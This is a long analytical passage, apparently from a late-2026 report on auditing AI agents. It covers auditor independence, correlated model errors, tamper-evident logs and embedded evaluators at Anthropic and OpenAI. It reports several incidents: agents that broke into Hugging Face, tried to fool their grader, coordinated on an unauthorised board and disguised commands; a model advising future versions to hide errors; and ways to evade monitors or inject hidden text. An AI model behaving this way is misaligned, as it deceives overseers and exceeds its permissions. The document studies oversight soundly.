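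OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it made this assessment. The rule about pausing is probably the more important change, because on 27 June an alert reached OpenAI's staff and they let the run continue.

The written reasoning that these monitors examine has become less dependable. Anthropic based its first explanation of its models' break-ins at real companies on what the models wrote, and had to withdraw it. Training can make this worse, because a model that loses reward for writing down a forbidden plan may learn to carry out the plan without writing it down. The monitors remain useful, since OpenAI found that the models in the Hugging Face case were still very open in their reasoning about trying to deceive the software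 that graded them. But a monitor that finds nothing suspicious in the reasoning gives only weak assurance, and the provider still has to check what the agent did.

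## How independent a check is: people, shared models and records

OpenAI uses AI models to monitor its agents, and auditors have begun to use agents to test every record instead of a sample. The manufacturer could likewise have a second agent repeat the purchasing agent's matching of invoices and orders. But if both agents run on the same model, the second may well accept the same forged invoice as the first.

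In a September 2026 preprint, Ghanem and Al-Bander ask three questions about any audit: who controls the auditor, which components the auditor and the agent share, and who could have altered the evidence. They argue that professional codes define independence too crudely for agents. Those codes treat it as a matter of people and money, and class an auditor as either independent or not.

### Three grades, of which the lowest counts

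The answer to each question is a grade from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor and the agent share | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators, who review their own work | The same model, instructions, filters, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | The same managers, though a second team does the review | Some tools, filters or hosting; the model version differs | The provider, or whoever runs the agent's computers |
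| 2 | A separate organisation, which the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | A provider that invents a record before it enters the log |
| 3 | A body that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component, and the auditor gets its data by a separate route | Only someone who breaks the protected hardware |

If either side will not disclose which model it uses, the second grade cannot exceed 1. This limit is strict because product names can be a poor guide to what two models have in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a Google model with one from a company called Writer. When both models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although neither company had publicly stated any connection between them.

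The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. The argument for this rule assumes that someone wants the agent to get a favourable opinion it does not deserve. That person could pressure the auditor, exploit a weakness that the auditor's model shares with the agent's, or alter the records, and only one of these has to work. An audit that runs the agent's own model on the agent's own account of its work therefore gets a 0, even if a regulator appointed the auditor.

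Current rules mostly address whether the people doing the check are independent. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, New York City's law on audits of hiring software requires impartial auditors but, like ISO/IEC 42006, does not mention shared models. A British government toolkit of September 2026 tells public bodies to have people outside the project team test their AI systems, but those people could still run their tests with the same model as the system under test.

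An audit can get a good grade and still not be useful, because an independent auditor can examine the wrong thing. Ghanem and Al-Bander call the result "well-attested irrelevance".

### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose the purchasing agent misses a fault, such as a forged invoice, with probability pA, and a second checker misses it with probability pB. If the misses are independent, the probability that both miss it is pA × pB.

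To allow for related misses, write 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The covariance of the two results is the probability that both miss, minus pA × pB. The correlation r is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √(pA(1 − pA)) and √(pB(1 − pB)). Rearranged, this gives:

P(both miss) = pA pB + r√(pA(1 − pA)pB(1 − pB))

Suppose 1,000 forged invoices arrive, and the agent and the second checker each miss 10% of them. If their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), about 10 forgeries get past both. With r = 0.44, about 50 do. With r = 1, the second checker misses the same 100 as the agent, so the manufacturer gains nothing from the second check.

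Adding more checkers helps less than one might expect. If n checkers each miss with probability p, and every pair has correlation r, the variance of the share that miss is p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)r]. For m independent checkers it would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent checkers the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, m approaches 1/r. With r = 0.5, a thousand checkers are worth no more than two.

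One reason for such correlations is common-cause failure, in which two systems fail together because they depend on the same component. For example, a hidden instruction that fools one copy of a model will probably fool another copy too. Safety engineers call the share of a component's failures that have a common cause its beta factor. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this idea to auditors. In their model, a shared component makes every checker miss a given fault with probability γ, and otherwise each checker misses it independently with probability q. The probability that all k checkers miss the fault is therefore γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ. Adding checkers quickly shrinks the second term but can't bring the total below γ.

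If each checker misses 10% of faults and 46% of its misses have a common cause, then γ, the share of faults missed through that cause, is about 4.6%. Adding more similar checkers cannot bring the share of missed faults below that. Adding a simple program that compares the account number on each invoice with the supplier list might, because the program would not depend on the model.

However, checkers that share nothing can still miss the same faults, because some inputs are simply hard. In a 1986 experiment by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson, 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than chance predicts. Taiko Toeda, who replicated Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, showed that variation in difficulty could produce the same correlation between pairs of checkers without setting a lower limit on the share of faults that all checkers miss. On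 that assumption, nine checkers would together miss 0.94% of faults, compared with 4.64% in the common-cause model. Ghanem and Al-Bander now treat 4.6% as the highest value for the limit that is consistent with the data. Researchers would have to test groups of at least three checkers to find out which explanation is right, because results from pairs fit both.

### Nine judges worth two votes

The 46% figure comes from an experiment on AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their majority answer as correct.

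The nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. Setting 9/(1 + 8r) equal to 2 gives r = 0.4375, close to the 0.44 that Ghanem and Al-Bander use. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge, who was right 71.8% of the time.

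Kohli's unrounded result was 2.18 votes, with an average correlation of 0.391. Using 0.391 instead of 0.44 makes a modest difference. A second checker catches a share (1 − p)(1 − r) of what the first one missed, so with a miss rate p of 10%, it catches about 55% when r = 0.391 and about 51% when r = 0.44. A separate test, in which the judges chose the better of two answers, did give a correlation of 0.44.

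Whether either number applies to audits is much less certain. Judging a pair of sentences is a short task with a fixed set of answers, while an auditor has to find the relevant records before judging them. Some answers counted as shared errors may also be reasonable responses to ambiguous questions. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth slightly more, 2.67 votes. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind current models. Newer models may make more similar errors, since Kim and colleagues found in data on more than 350 models that the more accurate ones had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

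*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about whether models agree too much can change drastically with the assumed baseline and the choice of models. For example, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Part of this correlation comes from the unpredictability of events and would appear with human forecasters too, because two sensible forecasters who both give an event a 60% chance will make the same error whatever happens.

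Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, compared the errors of four small open models on questions designed to catch common misconceptions. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. Kohli found that different models from one company were only slightly more alike than models from different companies, with a gap of 0.047, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. These results suggest that the manufacturer should check the purchasing agent with a different model, but that choosing one from another supplier may add little.

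A cheaper option is to give copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert. When Begin and colleagues did this with ten copies, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. In Kohli's experiment, asking judges to reason step by step raised the correlation, to 0.456.

People's judgments seem to differ from one another more than models' do. Kohli estimates that ten human labellers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, so a human auditor should add something that a tenth model would not, provided the auditor forms their own view. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people looked for failures in AI shopping assistants, with and without AI help. The help raised the success rate of their attacks from 4.0% to 14.2%, but they often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change. Ghanem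 and Al-Bander want a named person to sign every opinion and have the authority to withhold it. If that person mostly approves an AI's draft, the signature adds little to the check. An audit firm could have its staff write down their own judgment before they see the AI's.

### Four faults in the purchasing agent

Ghanem and Al-Bander use their model to compare audits of an agent much like the manufacturer's, which matches invoices with orders and receipts and flags exceptions. They consider four faults:

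- A supplier's note contains hidden text that stops the agent from flagging a mismatch.
- An invoice that the manufacturer has already paid arrives again with a different bank account.
- Somebody with access to the agent's computers removes an exception from the log afterwards.
- The agent and the auditor's own agent secretly coordinate to suppress a finding.

The last one is more plausible than it sounds, because OpenAI's agents organised their attack on Hugging Face through an unauthorised message board.

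The chance that an audit reveals a fault the agent missed is the product of three numbers. The first is the chance that the auditor reports the fault after finding it, which Ghanem and Al-Bander set at 60% for an internal team, 90% for an outside firm that the client pays and 100% for an auditor that a regulator appoints. The second is the chance that the auditor catches the fault, which ranges from 9.9% when the auditor uses the same model as the agent to 85.9% when they share nothing. The third is one if the records could reveal the fault and zero if they couldn't. Ordinary provider logs are enough for the hidden text and the repeated invoice, but the other two faults require records that nobody can alter undetected.

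| Audit | Grades | Hidden text | Repeated invoice | Altered log | Secret coordination | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, agent's model family, provider logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, agent's model family, tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different models, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% | 51.6% |
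| Outside firm, different models, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| Regulator-appointed auditor, different models, provider logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The worst case matters most when someone is trying to defraud the manufacturer, because they will choose the fault the audit is least likely to find. The regulator-appointed auditor has the best chance of finding the first two faults and no chance of finding the others, so a dishonest employee would edit the log. The outside firm that uses the agent's model family reaches 8.9% because it reports 90% of the 9.9% it catches. An internal team does far better than that firm if it uses different models and better records.

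All of these percentages are calculated from assumed parameters, not measured in real audits, as Ghanem and Al-Bander state. They show that under other plausible values, the internal team's 5.9% could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 77.3% drops to 45.8% if using several companies' models together is no better than using one different model.

The 9.9% catch rate implies a correlation of about 0.89 between an agent and an auditor on the same model. With the 0.68 that Begin and colleagues measured, the auditor's catch rate would be about 29%, and the outside firm's worst case would rise from 8.9% to 26%. But the 90% chance that a client-paid auditor reports bad news looks too high, since 29% of such audits in Gujarat contained a false pass. A lower chance would reduce the firm's figure.

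The zeros do not depend on these percentages, but they do depend on the model's assumption that the auditor sees only the logs. The bank's statements would expose a payment that somebody had deleted from the log, though not a deleted warning. The model also leaves out any fault that human auditors find by themselves, and it has no penalty for false alarms, so an auditor who flagged every invoice would look perfect.

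The model gives some reason to doubt the lowest-grade rule as well. The internal team with different models and the regulator-appointed auditor with provider logs both have an overall grade of 1, but their worst cases are 51.6% and 0%. An audit graded 2 on every question reaches only 45.8%, less than the internal team despite its higher overall grade. This happens because nobody has established that a 2 for people is as strong as a 2 for records. Ghanem and Al-Bander still prefer the lowest grade to an average. The average overstated an audit's worst-case performance in 92.2% of the 64 possible combinations, compared with 26.6% for the lowest grade. They concede that multiplying the grades predicts performance slightly better. They advise publishing all three grades, which seems right, since a buyer who sees "3, 3, 1" knows to ask about the logs.

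Ghanem and Al-Bander call for a study that would test the model by planting known faults in agents and counting how many each type of audit finds. So far they know of one outside use of their scheme, by a company that graded itself.

### Signed, witnessed and attested records

An ordinary log is a file that anyone who controls the computer can edit. A digital signature can reveal such edits. The logging program uses a secret key to compute a code from each record, and anyone can check the code with a matching public key. If the manufacturer changes a record that the software firm signed, the check fails. But the software firm can still delete a record, or use its secret key to sign a new version.

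An outside witness prevents the firm from doing that unnoticed. The logging program condenses the whole log into one short value, called a root, which changes if any record changes. It sends the root to the witness at regular intervals, say every evening. If the agent flags an invoice on Wednesday and an employee deletes the warning on Friday, the log will no longer match the root the witness received on Wednesday evening. The auditor can also check that the log behind each new root extends the previous log, which would expose a firm that kept two versions. The witness needs only the roots, so it never sees the invoices.

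The firm could still write a false record on Wednesday afternoon, before the root goes out. Attested execution is meant to prevent this by running the program in a protected part of the processor that the computer's owner cannot alter. The processor computes and signs a fingerprint of the program's code, and the key that signs the log is tied to that code. If the fingerprint matches the published one, an auditor can tell that the records came from the stated program and that nobody typed them in.

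In the model, attestation adds nothing to signatures and a witness, because none of the four faults involves records invented in advance. When Ghanem and Al-Bander add such a fault, the worst-case result of every audit without attestation drops to zero. Whether the manufacturer should pay for attestation therefore depends on whether it fears that the software firm or the provider would fabricate evidence from the start.

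Attestation proves which code ran, but that code may still be faulty. In one case that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, a package of safety filters loaded without most of its rules and gave no warning, so an auditor could have learned little from its name and version about what it was doing. The auditor also has to trust the maker of the processor, and researchers have broken into such protected areas before. For the purchasing agent, the software firm can attest only to its own program, so the provider would have to attest separately to the model. Cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer could eventually replace trust in the hardware, but they are not yet practical for the largest models.

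The EU AI Act does not require companies to protect their logs against tampering. Stronger protection also reduces privacy, because it means keeping more records for longer, and some will contain personal data. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest protecting only the records that the auditor's opinion depends on.

### Unaltered records can be incomplete

A log that is protected against tampering can still be incomplete. Suppose the software that connects the purchasing agent to the accounting system returns at most 500 payments per request, and the manufacturer made 600. The agent reviews 500 payments and reports no duplicates. Even if its log is signed, witnessed and attested, and every line is true, nobody has checked the other 100 payments. An auditor's program that reads the ledger through the same software will miss the same 100, even if the program contains no AI. The top grade for shared components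 therefore requires a separate route to the data.

A log can also have gaps because somebody turned it off. All five coding agents that Kovrr tested read their logging settings from a file or variable in the developer's home directory. An agent with logging switched off produces no records, so it looks the same as an agent that nobody used. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot now let a company's administrators impose logging settings that developers cannot change. A company can also set an alarm for when records stop arriving, though Kovrr believes that almost nobody does.

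An auditor also cannot safely rely on documentation to know which records a log contains. According to Kovrr, GitHub's documentation stated that its Copilot command-line tool would turn off log export rather than send data over an unencrypted connection. In Kovrr's test, the tool sent 407 kilobytes over such a connection without warning, including the text of prompts. Kovrr found a similar mismatch in an Anthropic product, which left prompts out of the log in one version and included them in another.

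In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish accountability from auditability. Accountability is the ability to determine whether an agent complied with the rules and who was responsible, and auditability is the system property that makes this possible. A system with tamper-proof but incomplete logs is only partly auditable. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state which items it was meant to cover, whether the program examined all of them, and what it left out and why. Without such a statement, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the items the program examined.

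The statement can be wrong, because the program that stopped at 500 payments may have mistaken them for the complete list. Even if the log's signatures are all valid, the bank's statements would still show the 100 missing payments.

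## Outside evaluators working inside a provider

The manufacturer's bank keeps its own record of the purchasing agent's payments. Usually no outside company keeps such a record of what a provider's models do during training or when the provider uses them internally, so anyone checking the provider's claims about this has to start from the provider's files. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside a provider with access close to that of its staff.

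Anthropic promised this kind of access in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six technology companies. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could fulfill that pledge with a three-week test of one model, so the agreements providers later made with particular evaluators matter much more.

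Anthropic says it cannot publish all safety-relevant information, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It shows this information to evaluators instead, and they publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Readers have to trust the evaluators' judgment about whatever stays secret.

### Who chooses, who pays and who edits

Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own outside evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that some experts see this as a threat to independence. The company and the evaluator first agree on which questions and models to cover. The evaluator then reads internal records, runs tests, interviews employees and drafts a report. The company may remove some material before the evaluator publishes the rest.

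METR, the non-profit with the most experience of this work, takes no payment from the companies it assesses. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations but accepts free use of the companies' models, partly for its own research and engineering. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR nearly meets this standard, but free use of expensive models is still a benefit that a company can withdraw.

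A redaction right is a provider's contractual right to remove material from an outside report. Its scope varies, and the terms changed considerably during 2026. A provider that must approve a report before publication can block it entirely. OpenAI had this power in June, when its communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed in the report.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack, except METR's description of the scope and terms of its work, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). This right comes close to a veto, because nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public. METR's main protection was a statement at the top of the report about whether OpenAI had removed anything important.

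In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and employee-like access to its systems. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which CNA describes as follows.

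| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | What a narrow investigation needs | Anthropic must approve it |
| Second | More information | Needs no approval; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may publicly challenge the redactions |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Its six staff can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on the risk of misaligned models. The METR staff cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

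Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's own practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories the two sides defined beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal the redacted material. These terms are much better than OpenAI's in June, but METR still cannot publish evidence in those categories, however important it is.

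SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing.

### OpenAI's four agreements

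On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six Apollo researchers will work within OpenAI for four months, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post from Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter that quotes the terms at length. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which OpenAI calls subversion. OpenAI has a particular reason to investigate this because it found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, had begun to leave notes advising future versions to hide errors from users (UA.News, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*).

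Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors or staff could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

These claims are specific enough that Apollo could disprove them. A single attempt at subversion in OpenAI's internal records would disprove the third. Confirming it is much harder, because Apollo would have to know that the records were complete and that it had recognised every attempt in them. The fourth claim concerns what would happen if a model did try, so Apollo will probably have to create examples of subversion and see whether OpenAI's monitors flag them.

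Apollo plans two reports, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. The first will cover what training rewarded, and the second will cover OpenAI's tests, its own use of the models, and whether anyone could detect subversion. Both will explain how Apollo worked and which questions it could not answer. OpenAI will supply relevant code, training data, models from different stages of training, and records of what the models did and which behaviour earned rewards. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. It may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

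The rule on information from employees is stricter. Apollo may publish something it learned in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if the monitor's records show the gap. Otherwise, it needs OpenAI to formally attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can only say that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions.

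There is a reasonable case for some rule like this, because employees can be mistaken and a published rumour could do real damage. But this version lets the company being examined decide whether the public learns of an unrecorded failure. A better rule would let Apollo publish what several employees had separately told it, marked as their account.

The other three agreements have different purposes. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for successful behaviour. METR will set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models late in their training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four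 firms*.

Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. It will publish some of its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he seems right. Goodfire may well help OpenAI build safer models, but that does not make it an assessor whose judgment outsiders can rely on.

### What METR learned inside the two companies

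METR investigated both companies before the newer arrangements could produce results. Its work at Anthropic began before the September promise and is separate from the embedded programme, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Even so, these investigations are the best evidence so far of what a small team can learn from inside a company.

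| | Hugging Face attack, at OpenAI | Speed of AI research, at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 26 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
| Main question | How did the agents behave, reason and work together? | Is AI speeding up the development of AI, and by how much? |
| People and time | Three people, six days on the premises | The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, over 11 weeks |
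| Main evidence | More than 70,000 messages and files; about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | Data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use; about 15 interviews |
| Redaction right | Any non-public information beyond scope and terms | Any non-public information |
| Effect of redactions | No important removals beyond those METR noted in the text | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

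Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research planned to spend two days on site at OpenAI. In their first report to OpenAI, they raised questions about how the company had put the data together, so OpenAI invited them back. In their second report, they pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again and supplied a fuller set. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

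METR concluded from the transcripts that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, although the attack had looked like a search for the answers to a test. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a general way to cheat. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised one command as another. All of this tampering was small in scale, but it means that agents had falsified part of the evidence before OpenAI handed it over.

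METR could not establish everything that happened. Its data lacked a small fraction of the agents' communication and activity. OpenAI had set the period as 26 June to 13 July, longer than Fortune reported, but nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's investigation and repairs, so METR could not judge why staff had let the run continue after the June alert. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

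OpenAI also limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the others. Readers can still follow an argument from a paraphrase, so this limit matters less than the limits on scope, which can leave decisions unexamined.

At Anthropic, METR asked whether models were improving faster than before. Much of its answer relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index for Anthropic's models has grown at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

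The estimate depends on the analysis method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. Two explanations for this gap are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR settled on roughly double the earlier rate, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

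METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure is hard to reconcile with only a doubling in the pace of progress, unless something other than staff productivity, such as computing time, limits research.

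METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, and said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. An outsider with only the public version could not have discovered this. Anthropic let the criticism appear even though it was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month and had a clear interest in the reliability of its published reports.

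Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its broadest conclusions and a table showing which kinds of important evidence it could discuss. McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help other companies go faster and so increase the danger.

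McCandlish's argument is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not to make METR the only outsider who judges it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so another competent evaluator might have reached a different conclusion. Anthropic could let a second evaluator or a government institute read the unredacted version under the same duty of secrecy.

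### Small teams that depend on an invitation

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks six people are too few to audit a frontier company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that people with an employee's access also receive as many documents as an employee does. They will spend much of their time keeping up with them, and some records will go unread.

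METR's experience supports him. To read 1,300 transcripts in the four weeks between their first visit and publication, the three Hugging Face investigators would each have had to read about 15 extremely long transcripts a day. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free model use for the investigation, so its models presumably did much of this work. Those models could share blind spots with the ones they were examining.

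A small team can still answer a narrow question well, and METR's findings about the agents' message board are detailed and useful. But readers may mistake an answer to one question for a verdict on the company. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, claiming that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. METR's investigation covered one of them. More evaluators would help, but training them takes time, and METR is already working at both companies.

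A company can also withdraw access or not offer it again. Apollo's engagement lasts four months, so OpenAI could end the arrangement by not renewing it. METR acknowledges that while writing its Hugging Face report, it was aware that harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this pressure affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, and its honesty about the pressure is to its credit. A contract could give evaluators a minimum term and require the company to publicly explain why if it ended the work early. The company could still refuse to renew, so only a law could make the access permanent.

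### Employee-like access

In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the November agreements are far narrower. According to her, only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

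The missing messages between employees could matter a great deal, because they are more likely than the transcripts to contain the reasons for a human decision. An evaluator could read every transcript from the Hugging Face attack without learning why OpenAI's staff had dismissed the June alert.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says assessors are getting deep access to the most important tools and models for judging safety claims. Even if both points are true, they don't make the access employee-like, because an ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without the company approving each one. Mowshowitz accepts that the agreements may satisfy the White House Accord but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise, and on the published terms he is right.

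One advantage of the narrower agreement, however, is that Apollo must report on four stated claims, so readers can see whether it addressed them. Anthropic's wider access will help METR find problems that nobody thought to ask about, but METR also has more freedom to decide what to examine, so readers may find it harder to tell what it left out. The best arrangement would require the evaluator to test a short list of claims and give it enough access to follow unexpected evidence.

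Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak with, though Apollo can suggest others. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, the researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An unlisted engineer who thinks a manager has ignored a danger therefore can't explain the problem to Apollo until OpenAI knows about the conversation.

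OpenAI has also dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they feared that OpenAI was retreating from its promise about embedded evaluators, and Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". In the parts of its statement to NPR, the American public radio network, that Boise State Public Radio carried, OpenAI defends the assessment programme but does not address the dismissals. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that there is a process for obtaining OpenAI's statements on what they learn informally.

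None of this establishes that OpenAI dismissed anyone for helping outsiders, but an employee may hesitate to speak to Apollo even without proof of retaliation. The day before Anthropic's October announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. OpenAI could adopt that proposal by letting evaluators speak to any employee without telling the company who it was, and by promising in writing not to punish employees who speak to them.

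### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to find risks before they harm the public. The comparison fairly describes the daily work. Bank examiners and METR's staff at Anthropic can both read internal documents as employees write them and ask follow-up questions while the people involved still remember what happened.

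Bank examiners and METR have very different powers, though. Examiners work for a public regulator, so a bank cannot pick more agreeable ones or send them away. The regulator has a legal right to the bank's records and can order the bank to change its conduct. METR is at Anthropic by Anthropic's invitation and cannot order the company to do anything. Krell adds that large banks get whole teams of examiners, whose members rotate, and that the examiners' methods have developed over decades.

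METR has one advantage over bank supervisors in that it can publish its findings, while they usually keep theirs confidential. But publication is also METR's only way to put pressure on a provider that ignores its advice. A redaction therefore weakens METR more than secrecy weakens a bank examiner, whose regulator can act on evidence the public never sees.

### Tests from outside, and customers' agents

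Outside evaluators can run some checks without working inside the provider. The evaluator's test questions and the provider's model can be placed in a protected computing environment, where the provider cannot read the questions and the evaluator cannot copy the model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind researchers on an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. MINT Research also describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark for which the secure computation took just over a minute, so this protection need not slow testing much.

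A serious weakness of ordinary outside testing is that a provider can prepare its model for a particular test. Hidden questions prevent this, but they would not have helped METR much with the Hugging Face attack, because METR needed records of what agents had already done and people who could explain those records.

Most embedded evaluation so far would also tell the manufacturer little about its purchasing agent. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on its own models during training and internal use, and METR's November assessment concerned the pace of Anthropic's research. If Apollo found that a model tended to hide its mistakes, the software firm would have good reason to add checks before using that model for payments. But METR's staff at Anthropic cannot open customer data, so they could not search the purchasing agent's requests for forged invoices, even if the agent ran on Anthropic's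 model and Anthropic had kept every request.

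## Why no single party can do all the work

METR's staff at Anthropic cannot see what the purchasing agent paid, and the manufacturer cannot see how Anthropic trained its models. Different contracts might close gaps like these, or the gaps might remain under any contract. Going through the seven assurance tasks one by one helps to show which.

### Seven tasks and five parties

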